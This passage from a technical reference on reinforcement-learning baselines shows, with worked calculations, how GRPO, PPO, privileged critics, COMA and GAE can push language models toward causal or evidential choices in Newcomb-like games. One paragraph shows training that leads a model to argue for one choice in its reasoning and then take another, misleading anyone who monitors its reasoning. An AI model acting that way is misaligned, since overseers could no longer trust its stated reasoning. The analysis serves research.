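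Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) also stress in *Beyond variance reduction* that the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward in each situation, is not the minimum-variance baseline, b*. Baselines equally far above and below b* give updates with the same variance, but Chung and colleagues found that they can lead noisy training runs to different policies.

### The dispute over GRPO and PPO

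GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) are two common algorithms for training language models. Both limit how much a batch of samples can change the policy. They differ here mainly in the baseline they use. GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, while PPO uses a critic's estimate.

In the 2026 comments on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, one person argued that GRPO produces CDT in the limit but PPO produces EDT. Another replied that defection earns more on average across many runs with the same weights, and that using fewer runs makes the update noisier without changing its average.

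The proof supports the reply. If the group average and the critic's estimate are both valid baselines, replacing one with the other leaves the average update unchanged. The critic doesn't need to be accurate for this, since an error that is the same for every action cancels out. (GRPO's group average includes the reward of the answer it is judging, and many versions also rescale the advantages, so GRPO raises some further questions of its own.)

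The first commenter then argued that training uses information about p, which gives an EDT agent a "tickle defence". Philosophers use this term for the point that EDT agrees with CDT when an agent already knows its own inclinations. On that reading, PPO is an evidential learner that defects anyway, and the disagreement is mostly about words. But REINFORCE only has to compare actions that were all drawn at the same p, which doesn't require knowing p.

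The commenter also cited a paper by Caspar Oesterheld, apparently *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), as evidence that some common algorithms produce EDT. The paper studies an agent that maximizes the score it receives from an overseer. The agent's own decision theory determines its choice if the overseer observes the payoff, but the overseer's decision theory determines it if the overseer observes only the action and rewards the payoff it expects. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, this second kind of overseer would give one-boxing a higher score if it reasoned according to EDT.

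REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO would all learn to one-box from such an overseer with any valid baseline, because one-boxing now earns the higher reward. The paper does not analyse the learning process, and Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory describes current reinforcement learning algorithms. The commenter eventually agreed that PPO produces CDT if the rewards come directly from the payoff matrix.

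The same discussion considered a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the model first reads a random string, so its probability of one-boxing differs from run to run. Across all runs, one-boxing might be correlated with a full box. The reply was that the original argument applies to each string separately, at least if the network can adjust its probability for each string independently. A calculation made for this reference shows that this assumption is unnecessary. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, two-boxing earns 5 more for every string, so REINFORCE's average update is −5 times the gradient of the average one-boxing probability, however the network shares its parameters. Subtracting a single baseline for all strings does not change this average update, because the baseline does not depend on the action.

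PPO could also differ from GRPO because, in tasks with several steps, it often uses the critic's estimates in place of some later rewards. The proof covers only the subtraction of a baseline, and Greensmith and colleagues show that replacing rewards with a fixed estimate can bias the average update.

Suppose a model states its choice in Newcomb's problem and then writes a few more words before the reward arrives. A critic trained on rounds from both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 could learn the pooled averages calculated earlier, 8.2 after one-boxing and 6.8 after two-boxing. If training used these estimates in place of the reward, the average update would favour one-boxing. A critic that does more than supply a baseline can therefore produce evidential behaviour, though the effect would fade as the critic learned from newer samples.

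### Samples from an older policy

Language model training often isn't on-policy. One copy of the model (the "sampler") generates answers while another (the "learner") trains on earlier ones, so the two are inevitably mismatched, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026).

Suppose the sampler cooperated with probability μ and the learner now cooperates with probability p. The average score, in log-odds, is

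μ(1 − p) − (1 − μ)p = μ − p,

so subtracting b changes the average update by −b(μ − p). This is zero only if b = 0 or μ = p.

For example, suppose the samples come from a policy that cooperated 90% of the time, and training has since reduced this to 80%. The recorded rewards still average 0.8 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. Importance weighting, a standard correction, multiplies each sample by the learner's probability of the action divided by the sampler's. The table shows both versions, calculated for this reference:

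| Baseline | Average update, uncorrected | Average update, importance-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.10 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| 1.7 | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Without the correction, the baseline determines whether the policy moves towards cooperation, towards defection or not at all. Adding 1 to every payoff has the same effect as lowering the baseline by 1, even though it doesn't change what CDT or EDT recommends.

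This shift does not consistently favour causal or policy-level decision making. Lowering the baseline pulls the learner towards the older policy, and raising it pushes the learner away. In the example, the older policy was more cooperative, so lowering the baseline favours cooperation. If the learner had instead moved from 90% to 95% cooperation, a baseline of 0.9 would shift the update by +0.045, towards more cooperation, and lowering the baseline would reduce that shift.

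Some methods use the shift deliberately. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes AsymRE, which sets the baseline below the average reward so that training learns more from successes than from failures. The paper shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that trains the policy to imitate the older policy's answers. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a similar result for a version with a penalty for departing from a reference model. They argue that the imitation makes training more cautious about answers that the samples do not cover well.

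*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately sampled mostly low-reward answers. When the baseline was the average reward of those samples, the model learned to produce answers that were bad but not the worst. Raising the baseline helped because it lowered the probability of the sampled answers more generally.

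Training on old samples can also push an action's probability down too far. In on-policy training, an action that becomes rare appears in fewer samples, so the push against it fades, whereas an old batch keeps supplying the action at its original rate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that negative rewards can then drive the policy's parameters towards infinity and eventually cause degenerate behaviour. It finds that a baseline can reduce the problem, but only by partly or fully ignoring the negative examples.

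Importance weighting restores the on-policy average, so subtracting a baseline again leaves the average update unchanged. But the weight for a long answer is the product, over all its tokens, of the learner's probability divided by the sampler's. If the learner gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the sampler did, the weight is about 21,000. Cao and colleagues note that the variance of such weights typically grows exponentially with length, which makes the method impractical for language models.

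They prove that, for a broad class of updates, the only alternative that keeps the optimal policy stable is to penalize departures from a reference model and use a baseline that, at the optimum, equals the best achievable average reward after the penalty. The average penalized reward of each prompt's samples meets this requirement.

Their theorems assume that rewards do not depend on the policy, so "optimal" means optimal in a fixed environment. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, that means the best response to a twin whose policy stays fixed. If the reference model cooperates 90% of the time and the penalty weight is 1, the stable policy cooperates 77% of the time, according to a calculation made for this report. Maximizing the penalized reward while accounting for the twin's response would give 96%.

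## What happens when the prediction is correlated with the action?

In Newcomb's problem, plain REINFORCE can learn to one-box when the predictor's forecast matches the sampled action. Three standard variance reduction methods can reverse this, so that training favours taking both boxes. These methods assume that anything an action did not cause carries no information about it, but an accurate forecast carries information about the action without being caused by it.

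In the earlier example, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time and a policy that one-boxes half the time, one-boxing leads by 9 to 6. If training adjusts the log-odds of one-boxing, REINFORCE's average update is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = +0.75, which is also the true slope. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference. Those for Newcomb's problem use Bell and colleagues' payoffs.)

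*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an observer could estimate EDT's values from a certain kind of record, and a batch of training samples is a record of that kind.

### A critic with access to the box

Engineers often give the critic information that the policy lacks. A robot might act on camera images while its critic receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. Researchers call such a critic privileged or asymmetric. The policy doesn't need the critic after training, so the extra information can improve the reward estimates without having to be available later.

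In Newcomb's problem, an obvious privileged input is the contents of the opaque box, which the predictor fixed before the choice. In the example, 90% of the rounds with a full box are one-boxing rounds, so the average reward with a full box is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5. With an empty box it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The critic learns these two numbers, V(box), and training subtracts them:

| Action | Box | Share of rounds | Reward | Reward minus V(box) |
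|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full | 45% | 10 | −0.5 |
| One-box | Empty | 5% | 0 | −4.5 |
| Two-box | Full | 5% | 15 | +4.5 |
| Two-box | Empty | 45% | 5 | +0.5 |

The average advantage is now −0.9 for one-boxing and +0.9 for two-boxing. One-boxing averaged 3 more than two-boxing before the subtraction and now averages 1.8 less. Training therefore makes two-boxing more likely, and the average reward falls from 7.5 towards 6.

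The subtraction has this effect because V(box) averages 9.9 in one-boxing rounds and 5.1 in two-boxing rounds. Subtracting it lowers one-boxing's average by 4.8 more than two-boxing's, which is enough to erase one-boxing's lead of 3. Once the critic's estimate cancels the box's value, the actions differ only by the 5 in the transparent box, which is in effect CDT's argument for two-boxing.

A better predictor doesn't restore the lead. After the subtraction, one-boxing's lead is

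−5 × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the action and the prediction. This is −1.8 at 90% accuracy and −0.2 at 99%, and it reaches zero only if the predictor is perfect. Without the critic, one-boxing's lead at 99% accuracy is 4.8.

The critic also makes the updates much less noisy, so a developer who monitored only the noise would see an improvement:

| Baseline | One-boxing's lead | Average update | Variance of the update |
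|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +0.75 | 16.3 |
| Average reward (7.5) | +3 | +0.75 | 2.25 |
| V(box) | −1.8 | −0.45 | 0.36 |
| V(box), reweighted | +3 | +0.75 | 26.0 |

The last row uses a correction to the baseline that *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) proves is unbiased. It multiplies the baseline by the policy's probability of the action, then divides by the probability of that action given the extra information. With a full box, the baseline becomes 10.5 × 0.5/0.9 = 5.8 for one-boxing and 10.5 × 0.5/0.1 = 52.5 for two-boxing. Across full and empty boxes, it averages 7.5 after either action, so one-boxing's lead returns to 3. But this reweighting makes the update noisier than having no baseline, and the correction is undefined for a perfect predictor.

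A defender of CDT might say that the critic corrects a mistake, since plain REINFORCE treats evidence about the box as an effect of the action. But privileged critics are usually justified on the grounds that they leave the average update unchanged, and here the critic reverses its direction. As with the overseer in Oesterheld (2019), the learner still reinforces whatever scores well, but the critic changes how actions are scored.

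### Uncaused information can still be correlated

Mesnard and colleagues apply the action-independence condition to extra information of this kind. In their example, Alice is learning football and wins a game mainly because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Plain REINFORCE would reinforce everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A baseline that includes Megan's skill would remove most of this undeserved credit, and it is valid because Megan's skill is independent of how Alice played.

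They also say, less formally, that the information "must not have been caused by the agent". In most tasks this agrees with the formal condition. In Newcomb's problem it doesn't, because the choice is correlated with the contents of the box but does not cause them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes Mesnard and colleagues' method as separating the effect of an action from luck, meaning everything outside the agent's control at the time. By that definition the contents of the box are luck, even though a one-boxer finds the money there nine times out of ten.

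Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give a causal rule for finding valid baselines. In a graph of what influences what, any function of variables that are not downstream of the action qualifies. The rule works if each action has its own source of randomness. In a footnote about an action that depends on extra noise, they warn that no other action may use the same noise. A predictor that reruns the policy with the same random seed reuses that noise. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls the resulting connection between actions and hidden states an "information link".

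Other proofs about privileged baselines make the same assumption:

- Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, studied systems driven by outside events, such as a program that assigns incoming jobs to two servers. Their baseline uses the whole sequence of future job arrivals. It reduced the variance of the updates 50-fold and raised the final reward by 33%. The proof that it adds no bias requires the arrivals to be independent of the action, given what the program observes.
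- Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, proved that a critic can use both the hidden state and the agent's history (its past actions and observations) without biasing the update. One step averages over the hidden state given the history alone, which is correct only if the next action reveals nothing further about the state.
- Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extended the result to any signal that depends on the hidden state, even the action that an expert with full information would choose. Their proof averages over the signal in the same way.

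In the example, the box has a 50% chance of being full given the history alone, and a 90% chance given the history and a choice to one-box. The theorems are correct for the environments they describe, but those environments exclude a predictor that has information about the action beyond what is in the history.

How an engineer models the problem can affect whether the box looks like a legitimate baseline input. In one model, the environment fills the box after the action, with a 90% chance that the contents match it. The box is then downstream of the action, so Weber and colleagues' rule excludes it from the baseline. In another, a simulator forecasts the action from the random seed, fills the box before the action and stores the contents as part of the state. The rewards have the same distribution, but the box now looks like an ordinary privileged input. To catch the problem, the engineer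 has to check where the random numbers come from as well as the order of events.

Mesnard and colleagues developed a method that tests for independence during training. One network extracts useful information from the whole episode, including events after the action, and a second network predicts the action from that information. Training penalizes the first network whenever these predictions are more accurate than the policy's own probabilities. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key long before it could open a door, while collecting apples of randomly varying value. An ordinary actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned much faster.

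They also tested the penalty in a simpler task, where the reward was highest when the agent's number matched a number it had been shown. The agent then received feedback that depended partly on its own choice. If the baseline used this feedback freely, it could account for the effect of the action, leaving an advantage of zero and nothing to learn. They call this "learned helplessness". Weakening the penalty sharply reduced performance. A perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same effect, because the contents of the box reveal the action exactly and subtracting V(box) leaves an advantage of zero. With the penalty fully enforced, the extracted information could not reveal the contents of the box, and the average update would favour one-boxing again.

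### Copies that share their randomness

In games with several agents, it is natural to include the other agents' actions in a baseline. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, a widely used method of this kind. COMA trains a team whose members share a reward, using a centralized critic that receives the global state and everyone's actions. Each agent's baseline is the average value of its possible actions, weighted by its policy, with the other agents' actions held fixed. The advantage therefore measures how much the agent's own action helped.

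In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, with teams of five marines, COMA won 81% of the time, compared with 71% for a version that used the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) gives the usual justification, action independence.

COMA's agents are copies in the sense that they share a single policy network and differ only in what they observe. The proof allows this, but it requires the agents to draw their actions independently because it relies on the team's joint policy being the product of their individual policies.

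The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how COMA's baseline can reverse the gradient when the other agent's action is correlated with the agent's own. Suppose two copies of a policy receive the same prompt and the same random numbers, so they always choose the same action. Cooperating then earns each copy 1 and defecting earns 0, so plain REINFORCE learns to cooperate. COMA's baseline holds the twin's action fixed, and if it is applied to each copy's own reward, defecting always earns 1 more. (If the reward were the pair's total, cooperating would be better whatever the twin did, and there would be no dilemma.) If the policy cooperates 90% of the time, the advantage is −0.1 after cooperating and +0.9 after defecting. The average update to the log-odds of cooperating is then −0.09, although the true slope is +0.09, so training pushes the policy toward defecting.

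That is the same average update as in the earlier example, where the copies drew their actions independently. COMA's baseline removes any effect of the correlation between the copies' actions, so training treats perfectly synchronized copies as if they were independent agents with the same action probabilities.

### Counting only later rewards

Leaving out earlier rewards means crediting each action only with its reward-to-go, the rewards that follow it. Mesnard and colleagues explain that crediting an action with earlier rewards is pointless because an action can only affect what comes after it. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists the total reward and the reward-to-go among several weights that give the same average update. Dropping the earlier rewards has the same effect as subtracting them as a baseline,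 so it is valid only if they are independent of the action.

Consider a variant of the rescue example discussed earlier. A benefactor gives the agent 10 if it predicts that the agent will hand over 5 later. The agent then decides whether to pay, without seeing whether it received the money. If the benefactor's prediction matches the agent's action with a given accuracy, the averages are:

| Accuracy | Total reward if the agent pays | Total reward if it refuses | Paying's lead, total reward | Paying's lead, later rewards only |
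|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | +3 | −5 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 0.1 | +4.8 | −5 |

Training on the total reward favours paying whenever the prediction's accuracy is above 75%. If training counts only the rewards that come after the choice, paying always scores 5 less than not paying, because the payment is the only thing that happens after the choice.

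Apart from a constant 5, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with paying in place of one-boxing. But in Newcomb's problem the 10 arrives after the choice, so the reward-to-go includes it. A developer could therefore reverse what the policy learns just by recording the same reward before the choice instead of after it.

At p = 0.5 and 90% accuracy, dropping the earlier reward and subtracting a baseline of −2.5 removes all the variance, so every update is exactly −1.25, towards refusing. This would have no downside with a policy-reading predictor, as in the original rescue example, but with an action-matching predictor, dropping the earlier reward also removes the reason to pay.

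*Causal Policy Gradients* (Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh, 2021) generalizes the idea to tasks whose reward has several parts. An engineer draws a diagram showing which parts of an action influence which parts of the reward, and training ignores the unconnected pairs. The paper proves that this adds no bias if the diagram matches the environment. Here, a correct diagram would connect the choice to the loss of 5 but not to the 10 received earlier, and the agent would learn to refuse. The framework also assumes that each part of the action has its own outside source of randomness. A benefactor who can forecast the random draw violates this assumption even if every arrow in the diagram is correct.

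### Critics that replace later rewards

Using a critic's estimates in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping. Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, controls how much training relies on such estimates. At each step it computes an error,

δ = reward + estimate at the next step − estimate at this step,

and, ignoring discounting, it sets the advantage of an action to

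δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …,

where δ₀ is the error at the step when the action was taken. When λ = 1, the estimates of later rewards cancel, leaving the observed rewards minus a baseline. When λ = 0, only δ₀ remains, and the critic's next estimate replaces everything that happens later. Lower values reduce noise but, as Schulman and colleagues show, introduce bias if the critic is inaccurate.

Suppose that two-boxing pays its extra 5 immediately, the opaque box pays one step later, and the critic receives neither the action nor the contents of the box. After either choice, the critic's estimate of the coming payment is 5, the overall average. With a 90% accurate predictor, the payment actually averages 9 after one-boxing and 1 after two-boxing. The advantage includes only a fraction λ of this difference of 8, so one-boxing's lead is

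−5 + 8λ.

Training favours one-boxing when λ is above 0.625 and two-boxing when it is below, because at lower values the immediate reward of 5 is larger than the part of the later payment that still counts.

Longer delays make the problem worse. If the reward comes k steps after the choice and the critic receives no new information in between, the lead is −5 + 8λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the lead is slightly positive at nine steps and negative at ten. If every token of a language model's answer counts as a step, a short sentence between the choice and the reward would be enough to make the lead negative.

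A critic that also receives the past action avoids this bias. It predicts 9 after one-boxing and 1 after two-boxing, which restores a lead of 3 at every λ. Adding the contents of the box causes a different problem:

| Critic's input | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the action nor the box | −5 | −1 | +2.6 | +3 |
| The past action | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| The past action and the box | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

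In the last row, the critic predicts the later payment exactly, so λ has no effect. But the critic's estimate before the choice is V(box), which reproduces the earlier reversal. Raising λ to 1 can correct the first row, but not this one.

Baisero and Amato found a related memory problem in ordinary tasks. In their two heaven-and-hell tasks, an agent can visit a priest to learn which of two paths leads to heaven. Its later success depends on whether it has made the visit, but the hidden state doesn't record this. A critic that received only the state performed poorly on most of their eight navigation tasks. Adding the agent's history fixed the problem, and in the heaven-and-hell tasks the agent learned only when the critic had both inputs.

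*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) simplifies this design by giving the critic the state and the policy's own memory instead of the full history. In a simulation of one drone chasing another, the simpler design learned faster and performed better than the history-and-state version. Either design would suit ordinary tasks with hidden information, but in Newcomb's problem with an action-matching predictor, both would receive the contents of the box as part of the state and so favour two-boxing.

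### Does language model training meet the premise?

These reversals occur only if the prediction is correlated with the action while the model's weights and prompt stay fixed. A predictor's success rate does not establish this correlation, as Neal's example of the two groups showed.

Agreement rates between models also can't show whether their individual random draws are linked. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures the similarity of two models partly by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models that answered at random would agree on about 34% of the questions. A much higher rate could result from similar dispositions alone.

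**Shared seeds** would create such a link. Two copies with the same weights, prompt and random numbers would write the same answer, provided their hardware performed the calculations identically. Developers have a reason to avoid this in training, because identical answers give an algorithm such as GRPO nothing to compare. The link would be easier to create by accident if the copies received slightly different prompts, such as "you are player 1" and "you are player 2", with the same seed. Their answers could then differ while remaining correlated. Otherwise, a predictor that runs the model separately is a policy-reading predictor, even if it reads all the reasoning from its own run. (Training can also reinforce the predictor's run itself, which changes the problem in a way that a later section covers.)

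Near-deterministic decoding makes actions easy to predict but gives the model little to learn from. If the model always chooses its most likely answer, it never tries the alternative on the same prompt, though it can still choose differently on different prompts. Suppose it gives one-boxing a probability of 60% on one wording of the problem and 40% on another. It will always one-box on the first and two-box on the second. A predictor with access to the weights will predict both choices, so the reward will be 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing.

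The update from these rewards depends on the baseline and on which probabilities training uses to compute the score. With the original 60% and 40%, a single baseline of 7.5 gives an update of (10 − 7.5) × 0.4 = +1 on the first wording and (5 − 7.5) × (−0.4) = +1 on the second, both of which favour one-boxing. A separate baseline for each prompt, which GRPO and an accurate critic provide, would subtract 10 from the first reward and 5 from the second, leaving no update. The baseline matters here because the samples don't follow the probabilities used in the score. If training used the actual probabilities of 100% and 0%, the score would be zero, so the update would be zero with any baseline.

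**Predictors that read the reasoning** are more plausible, because many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another agent or a monitor could read it before the answer is given. Suppose the final answer follows the conclusion of the reasoning 90% of the time, and the predictor fills the box if the reasoning favours one-boxing. The prediction then matches the answer 90% of the time, as in the original example, but here the match has an ordinary causal explanation. The model sampled the reasoning before the predictor filled the box, so the reasoning is itself an action that affects the reward.

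The average reward is 10.5 after reasoning that favours one-boxing and 4.5 after reasoning that favours two-boxing, so training reinforces the first kind. But the contents of the box are fixed once the reasoning is complete, and taking both boxes then earns 5 more than taking one. If the model can adjust its reasoning and its answer separately, the average update pushes it to argue for one-boxing and then take both boxes, which earns 15. Someone who read only the reasoning would wrongly expect the model to take one box.

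A critic whose input is the text so far does not distort either update. Just before the final answer, its estimates are 10.5 and 4.5, the same values that caused the first reversal. Here they are a valid baseline for the answer because, given the reasoning, the remaining randomness in the answer is independent of the box. They would not be valid for the reasoning. A privileged critic given the contents of the box before the model started writing would subtract 10.5 from the average reward of one kind of reasoning and 4.5 from that of the other, which would erase the lead of 6 and leave only the incentive to take both boxes.

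## What do group-relative baselines and normalization do when samples affect one another?

Many language models learn by comparison. Training draws several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If the samples also play against each other, each action changes the others' rewards, and so changes the average that training compares it with. Training then rewards a sample for beating its peers, and it can penalize acts that CDT, EDT and policy-level reasoning all recommend. Many algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized update. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

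### GRPO, RLOO and Dr. GRPO

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in 2024. It needs no critic, which would be expensive to train for a language model. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and a grader gives them rewards R₁ to Rₙ.
2. Training calculates the average reward, R̄, and the standard deviation, s.
3. Answer i receives the advantage (Rᵢ − R̄)/s.
4. Every token of the answer gets this advantage, and training divides the answer's contribution by its length.

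RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses a slightly different baseline, the average reward of the other answers:

bᵢ = (sum of all rewards except Rᵢ)/(n − 1).

Leaving out Rᵢ makes this a valid baseline, provided that answer i has no effect on the other rewards. GRPO's average includes Rᵢ, which looks like a violation of action independence. The effect is harmless when the answers are independent, because

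Rᵢ − R̄ = (n − 1)/n × (Rᵢ − bᵢ).

Including the answer's own reward therefore shrinks every advantage by the same fraction, which a larger step size can undo.

The two divisions are less innocent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing both and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is simply Rᵢ − R̄. If one answer in four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the three methods give:

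| Method | Advantage of the right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +1 | −0.33 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer, so training does less to keep wrong answers short. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO, which divides by length and by the standard deviation of rewards, and with Dr. GRPO, which does neither. Answers kept growing under GRPO even after reward gains had slowed, but they stopped growing under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers were much shorter. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, it doesn't show the separate effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

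The length term could also matter in a twin prisoner's dilemma. If arguments for cooperating were twice as long as arguments for defecting, the term would halve the penalty on each token of the cooperative arguments, but those tokens would still be penalized.

### When the samples play each other

Suppose the group has two samples, which play the twin prisoner's dilemma against each other. One cooperates and earns −1, and the other defects and earns 2. The average is 0.5, so their advantages are −1.5 and +1.5. If the cooperator had defected, both would have earned 0, so cooperating lowered its own reward by one point and raised the average by half a point.

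In a larger group, each sample can play all the others and receive its average payoff. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* scored samples this way, in groups of 16. In a group of n samples, one that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 point, and the others gain 2 points in total. The group's total rises by 1, so its average rises by 1/n, and the sample's advantage falls by 1 + 1/n.

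The average push towards cooperation is therefore −1 − 1/n, where a valid baseline gives −1. (These are slopes with respect to p, the probability of cooperating. For log-odds, multiply by p(1 − p).) The table compares this with separate plays, in which each sample meets a fresh copy whose reward stays out of the baseline:

| Group size | Group average, separate plays | Group average, samples play each other | Leave-one-out, separate plays | Leave-one-out, samples play each other |
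|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1 | −1.67 |
| 16 | −0.94 | −1.06 | −1 | −1.13 |

A leave-one-out baseline excludes the sample's own reward, but this does not solve the problem because the sample's action still affects the other samples' rewards. Without a baseline, the average push is −1 even when the samples play each other, so the extra push comes entirely from subtracting the baseline.

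The average is the same whether each sample plays all the others or just one, since a cooperator gives away 2 points in either case. Playing all the others reduces the noise. Every cooperator in the group then gets the same grade and every defector gets a higher one, so any group that contains both moves the policy towards defection.

In this game, the contest only speeds up a change that a valid baseline would also produce. With 16 samples, the difference is small enough that a developer would probably not notice it.

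### Beating one's peers

The direction can change in other games. Suppose that an act changes the actor's reward by d and the rewards of the rest of the group by D in total. The group average changes by (d + D)/n, so the push towards the act is

d − (d + D)/n = [(n − 1)d − D]/n.

With a leave-one-out baseline from separate plays, the push would be d, the causal effect on the actor's own reward. The slope of the policy's average reward is d + D, because every sample also receives what the others give. For a group of 16:

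| Act | Effect on the actor (d) | Total effect on the other 15 (D) | Push with the group average | Slope of the policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with the twin | −1 | +2 | −1.06 | +1 |
| Help others at a small profit | +0.1 | +2 | −0.03 | +2.1 |
| Harm others at a small loss | −0.1 | −2 | +0.03 | −2.1 |
| Gain without affecting anyone | +0.1 | 0 | +0.09 | +0.1 |
| Take from others | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.10 | 0 |

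The second row shows an act that all the theories would recommend. It benefits the actor whatever the others do, and far more if the copies do it too. Training makes it less likely because each of the others gains 0.133 on average, more than the actor's 0.1. In the third row, training reinforces an act that hurts everyone, including the actor. A model trained this way would not be learning CDT, because a causal reasoner who cares only about its own reward has no reason to lower that reward to reduce someone else's.

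The economist Mark Schaffer studied the same comparison in evolutionary game theory in the late 1980s. In a small population, a strategy spreads if it earns more than its rivals, and it can do this by lowering their payoffs as well as by raising its own. Schaffer showed that evolution in a finite population therefore favours maximizing the difference between one's own payoff and the average payoff of the others, which is the leave-one-out advantage. He applied this to firms that share a market. A firm that expands beyond its most profitable output lowers the market price, and if its rivals lose more than it does, its profit rises relative to theirs.

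A larger group weakens the effect if D stays fixed. The helpful act in the second row becomes favorable again, on this measure, in groups of more than 21. But if the whole group plays a single game, D may grow with the group. For example, an act that gives the actor 0.1 and every other member 0.2 lowers the actor's advantage at any group size. An act that gives everyone the same amount, including the actor, changes no one's advantage, so the policy never learns to do it.

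*CoRPO* (2025) criticizes GRPO more generally for measuring an answer against other sampled answers instead of an absolute standard. For answers to a mathematics problem, the other samples only provide an estimate of the policy's average reward, and comparing with them does not change the direction of the average update. The comparison makes samples compete only when one sample can change another's reward.

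### Baselines that avoid the contest

One repair is to leave out the sample's games as well as its reward. The baseline for sample i would then average only the payoffs that the other samples earned against each other. Those payoffs don't depend on i's action, so the push in the twin prisoner's dilemma returns to exactly −1. This repair needs at least three samples but no extra plays.

Self-play for competitive games often uses a baseline of this sort. In *GameSmith* (2026), a model plays invented two-player games against a copy of itself. The baseline for each decision is the expected result from the player's seat plus a fixed estimate of how good the position is. Neither part depends on the action taken, so the baseline is valid.

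Those games are also zero-sum, which by itself removes the problem. When one player's gain is the other's loss, D = −d and the formula above gives d. Beating one's opponent is then the same as maximizing one's own reward, so experiments with zero-sum games can't reveal a bias that would appear in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses a separate baseline for each role in a game, since the player who moves first may have an advantage. It argues that a single baseline for both roles biases the gradients. But the earlier proof shows that a shared baseline adds only noise, not bias, as long as it doesn't depend on the action.

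When several models work as a team, training can instead compare whole team performances. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MAGRPO. In one task, two small models summarize the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. The pair makes several joint attempts, each with a single reward, and both models receive the same advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the group average. The models affect each other within an attempt, but the attempts are independent, so one attempt does not change another's reward.

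Applied to the twin prisoner's dilemma, MAGRPO would favour cooperation, but because of the shared reward and not the baseline.

When a team shares a reward, a member who contributes nothing still gets credit if the team succeeds. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the reward the team would have earned without that member. For example, if three models vote on an answer, the method removes one vote and counts again. When all three agree, removing any one vote doesn't change the result, so each model gets a contribution of zero.

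Li and colleagues describe the updates from a shared reward as noisy and biased. If the voters draw their answers independently, the updates are noisy but not biased, and the result without a member's vote is a valid baseline for that member, as in COMA. But Li and colleagues' method then squashes the contributions into a fixed range and divides them by their standard deviation, and these steps change the average update.

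### Dividing by the standard deviation

Within a single group, GRPO divides every advantage by the same number. If the group is large and each sample gets an independent draw of the environment, that number hardly varies between groups, so the division changes the length of the step but not its direction. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an automatic way to adapt the step size.

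Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the step size becomes when rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the n answers are right, GRPO's update for that prompt is

√(k(n − k))/n × (average score of the right answers − average score of the wrong ones).

"Score" here means the gradient of the log-probability. An evenly split group produces the largest step, and a unanimous group produces none.

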